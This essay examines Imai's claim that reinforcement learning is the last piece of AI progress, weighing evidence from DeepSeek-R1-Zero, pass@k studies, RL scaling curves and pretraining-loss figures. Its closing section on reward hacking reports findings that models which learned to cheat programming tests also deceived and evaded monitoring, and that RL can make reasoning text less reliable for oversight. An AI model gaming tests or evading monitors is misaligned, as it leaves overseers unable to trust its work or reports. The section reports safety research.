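Another gap is that Imai announces an "era" of scaling RL but presents scaling laws only for ordinary training and for thinking time. Scaling thinking time is different from scaling RL, because developers pay for RL during training, while thinking time costs money with every question a user asks. Imai gives no curve that shows how much ability a model gains from ten times as much RL. Silver's question about a new scaling law is the right one, but the slides give only Silver's own answer to it.

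Imai thinks the slowdown in ordinary scaling, together with DeepSeek's published methods, gives Japanese developers a chance to compete through skill. He says Japan could not even reach the starting line between 2022 and 2024, when rivals had nearly a hundred times as many AI chips, and he compares its position to fighting warplanes with bamboo spears. His own argument supports less optimism than this, because if RL also improves with scale, developers with the most chips will have the advantage there too.

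### How his view developed

Imai gave RL much less prominence in public a year earlier. His book 『生成AIで世界はこう変わる』 came out in January 2024, when the best-known use of RL in language models was RLHF. In a short review for a Japanese engineering society, Keita Takahashi of Nagoya University highlights the book's plain explanations of neural networks, transformers and diffusion models (the usual technique for generating images), but doesn't mention RL. Because the review is short, the omission is only weak evidence of the book's emphasis.

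On 8 August 2024, Imai told an education ministry panel that within five years AI would surpass people in almost all white-collar abilities, with the knowledge of a PhD holder in every field. He also expected it to be able to do a considerable part of physical work, and research to become largely automatic in fields that need only a computer, such as mathematics. He said it would not be very honest for a researcher to forecast further ahead.

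Imai based the white-collar forecast on scaling laws and on agents that combine tools. RL appears in those slides only as one of his research fields. He listed logical reasoning among AI's weaknesses, but expected larger models, better prompts and external tools to fix it. He cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that, together with AlphaGeometry, had just reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He described the pair as language models plus search, although AlphaProof had learned to prove theorems through RL.

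OpenAI released o1 on 12 September, five weeks after the meeting. In his 2025 talk, Imai counts this as fulfilling his first forecast, but he now words the forecast as AI reaching the level of PhD holders in white-collar abilities. He no longer includes the stronger claim that AI would surpass people in almost all such abilities. o1's success on science questions and programming contests gives only narrow support even to the weaker forecast, which covers office work in general.

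He also considers the research forecast almost met within six days, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system that could propose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. It was a striking early example, but one system that writes machine learning papers doesn't automate most research in mathematics and computer science.

In his August 2024 forecasts, Imai expected better reasoning to come from scale and tools, but within weeks it came from o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with large-scale RL. That probably explains why RL, his own specialty, had become the "last piece" by June 2025 after being almost absent from those forecasts.

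By then he had also become bolder about timing. He told the ministry that AI researchers' predictions are almost always right about what will happen and wrong only in setting the date too late, so "ten years" should be read as about three. His examples include Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who said in 2014 that machines would need at least 20 years to understand images. But a prediction without a deadline can hardly turn out false, and Imai chose cases in which progress came early. He names only one major exception, human-like movement by real robots.

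His most specific forecast in that talk extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. Imai infers that agents could do a month's work between about 2028 and 2031. The arithmetic is sound, since a task length of about one hour in early 2025 would reach roughly 167 hours, a working month, after seven and a half doublings, in mid-2029. However, METR's lengths are for tasks that agents complete about half the time, and an employer would usually want a higher success rate.

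In March 2026 Imai spoke at a symposium on farming and fishing villages. In his slides, *農山漁村 x AIに関わる 2026年のAI研究重要トピック*, which the agriculture ministry hosts, he says that scaling training resources may lead to AGI by around 2030. The scaling slide is nearly the same as in 2025, but the line about thinking time is missing, and he doesn't mention RL. This was a short talk for people interested in farming, so these omissions don't mean he had changed his mind.

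Imai thinks world models, the learned simulations he used in his own StarCraft research, will probably succeed agents as the main technology. He says they can generate the experience a robot needs when practice in the real world is too difficult. This addresses a problem RL has outside mathematics and code, where attempts are slow and expensive. By 2026, then, he expected at least one more major piece after reinforcement learning, which he had called the last.

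## How much of recent AI progress does reinforcement learning explain?

RL probably explains a large part of the progress language models made between late 2024 and late 2025, the period in which Imai gave his talk. Its share since then is less clear, because pretraining has started to improve quickly again. The evidence comes from experiments that compare models before and after RL, and from figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026.

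### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest before-and-after comparison is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Developers usually show a model worked examples of good reasoning before they apply RL. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the examples because the team suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They told a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to write out its reasoning before each answer. An automatic check gave equally weighted rewards for a correct result and for keeping to the format, and neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

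The team trained it with GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

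Pretraining was the same before and after, so the gain must come from RL. Some of it may come from better formatting, since a purely pretrained model often ignores the requested format and an automatic checker then marks its answer wrong. Better formatting is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

The "aha moment" that Imai describes comes from this experiment. DeepSeek-AI found that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered its work, but its answers had been growing longer throughout training. Scores and answer length also jumped together after the developers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200.

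### Can RL teach a model something new?

The pretrained model scored 15.6%, but it might solve some of the other problems once in a hundred attempts. Researchers test for this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 1%, so its pass@1 is 5.5%. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, which raises its pass@1 to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the RL model still solves only the first, so its pass@256 is 50%. The pretrained model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which gives it an expected pass@256 of 96%.

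In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

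Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could clearly judge six AIME problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, and the model had produced at least one sound solution to five of them. The sample is small, but their programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

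They also looked for the "aha moment" in a model that had not been trained with RL. Among 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems, they found long, correct solutions in which the pretrained model reconsidered its own steps. Several earlier studies they cite also traced this kind of reflection to pretraining. RL seems to have made a rare behavior common, so Imai goes too far when he treats that behavior as something learning from examples had not produced.

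Learning from examples did better than RL on one measure. Training a small model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a technique called *distillation*, made it outperform the original model however many attempts each was allowed. But R1 had learned to reason through RL, so this result doesn't show that RL was unnecessary.

Yue's team left open whether much longer training would change the result. The ProRL researchers, who experimented with unusually long RL runs in 2025, argued that it does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, describes the case for this view, which is that RL can lead a model to solutions that are new to it, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

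Newer experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training, rather than only the total. After training, the model could solve some problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved some that the pretrained model could. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. However, 256 failures don't prove that the pretrained model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 77% of the time, so RL may have made existing but very rare solutions more likely.

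The effect of RL also depends on the type of task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), RL didn't widen the range of mathematics problems that a model could solve, in line with Yue's result. It did help on questions where the model needed the result of one search to know what to search for next, while supervised training on the same data made the model worse. The experiment was small, with a single 7-billion-parameter model searching ten paragraphs of text, but it is closer to the agents in Imai's argument than a mathematics test is. The paper's explanation is that RL makes the model more likely to use useful strategies, which helps only if the model already tries them occasionally.

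For most users, it makes little difference whether RL teaches a model new solutions or makes it more likely to produce ones it could already find. A person who asks a question normally gets one answer and has no answer key for picking the correct one out of 256. If RL raises the rate of correct solutions from one attempt in a hundred to nine in ten, the model becomes much more useful. The weaker claim, that RL makes existing solutions more likely, is enough for Imai's case to explain why reasoning models improved so much.

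### How far does RL scale?

Imai says that performance rises without limit as training grows, but he bases this on scaling laws for pretraining. The first large study of the same question for RL found curves that flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed this formula:

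R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, suppose a model starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 43% at 5,000 GPU-hours, about 58% at 50,000 and about 61% at 500,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds almost 15 percentage points, and the second adds only about 3.

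Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This supports Imai's premise that developers can scale RL and know roughly what they will get.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training data and one method. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and some technical changes also raised it. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, for example, raised it from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra computation would have taken the less precise version past 52%, which counts against Imai's remark that clever algorithms may not matter.

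Later work makes the ceiling less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the flattening curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in computation improves performance by the same amount. Both fit the measured results almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the plateau. Forecasts were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation already used, and less reliable in programming and planning. That is too short a range for predicting the effect of ten times as much RL.

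The computation RL requires is a more immediate limit. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL used 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of its pretraining computation, and that RL computation grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3. From R1-Zero's starting point, one tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5% of the pretraining budget, and another would bring it to 375%. Developers could increase RL computation quickly at first because it started so small, but they can't repeat tenfold increases many times, because each adds ten times as much computation as the one before.

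### Is RL the last piece?

The best evidence for RL's importance comes from models with similar pretraining but very different abilities. Developers measure pretraining by its *loss*, also called log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Loss is lower when a model predicts text better, and a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%.

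Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling law Imai cites, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that this loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns through RL. The following figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists from Kaplan's article, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an Anthropic index of general capability.

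| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores also rose across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 140, with nearly constant loss.

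Reinforcement learning also fits the timing of recent progress, though not perfectly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it began five months before OpenAI released o1, so something else may have started it.

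Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5. Imai's account was therefore a good description of the field in June 2025. It has been less accurate as a forecast, because pretraining then began to improve much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

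Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links this improvement to the abilities that followed. According to 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (2026), a Chinese news summary of his figures, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appear once loss falls below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model could solve one long-standing open mathematics problem after another. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that methods other than pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

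This evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. The models that solved open problems had also been trained with RL, so their success doesn't show what pretraining alone would have achieved.

A more direct challenge to Imai concerns reasoning, which he credits to RL. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out any steps. Models with lower pretraining loss did better, and some changes to the network's design also helped. Pretraining thus improves a kind of reasoning that doesn't depend on the long written solutions Imai describes.

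Richard Sutton objects that today's RL is itself incomplete. In a 2025 essay, he and Silver argue that agents should learn from one long stream of experience, as people do over a lifetime, while language models mostly handle short, separate conversations. R1-Zero stopped learning after 10,400 steps, and nothing a user tells it afterwards changes its network. They also warn that a model trained to imitate human thinking may inherit its errors. If they are right, AI also needs agents that keep learning while they work, which more training of the present kind won't produce.

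### Why the shares are hard to separate

The closest thing to a measurement of reinforcement learning's share comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimates that, with pretraining loss held constant, the capability of open reasoning models improves at 52% of the overall rate for the best open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). This suggests that about half of their progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

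That half includes RL, but also distillation, better examples for supervised training, longer thinking time and tools such as web search. R1 itself combined different kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, describes how, after a first round of RL, DeepSeek-AI had the model generate solutions, selected the good ones, trained on about 800,000 examples and then applied RL again. Ivanov also cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models.

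Even complete records of how developers built these models might not be enough to assign RL a single share of the progress, because each training stage changes what the others can achieve. Suppose a model scores 10 on some test. Better pretraining alone would raise it to 20, RL alone to 12, and both together to 60. Counting RL first credits it with 2 of the 50 points gained, or 4%, while counting it after pretraining credits it with 40 points, or 80%. Both calculations are correct, and the final score of 60 is no reason to prefer either.

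The example is extreme, but pretraining does affect how much a model can gain from RL. GRPO can't learn from problems that a model never solves, and better pretraining leaves fewer of them. To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train several models with the same RL but different amounts of pretraining. Companies rarely publish such experiments on their strongest models.

### Reward hacking

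Relying more on RL also creates safety risks, since training strengthens whatever earns the reward. DeepSeek-AI used automatic checks for reasoning because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale RL. They still needed learned rewards to make R1 helpful in ordinary conversation, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

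Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but a program can still pass its tests without doing its job. According to a Sina Finance column by 极客慢生活 (2026), Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and evade monitoring, including in situations their training had not covered. Wang and colleagues found that RL can also give models more control over what they write in their reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable for catching such behaviour.

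For this reason Kaplan is wary of an industry limit based on pretraining loss alone. Such a limit would encourage developers to get more of their progress from RL, which may be more dangerous.

Imai's five-step argument doesn't address reward hacking. This problem most affects his forecast of agents that can do a month's work, because few projects that long have a test that reliably distinguishes good work from work that only looks good.
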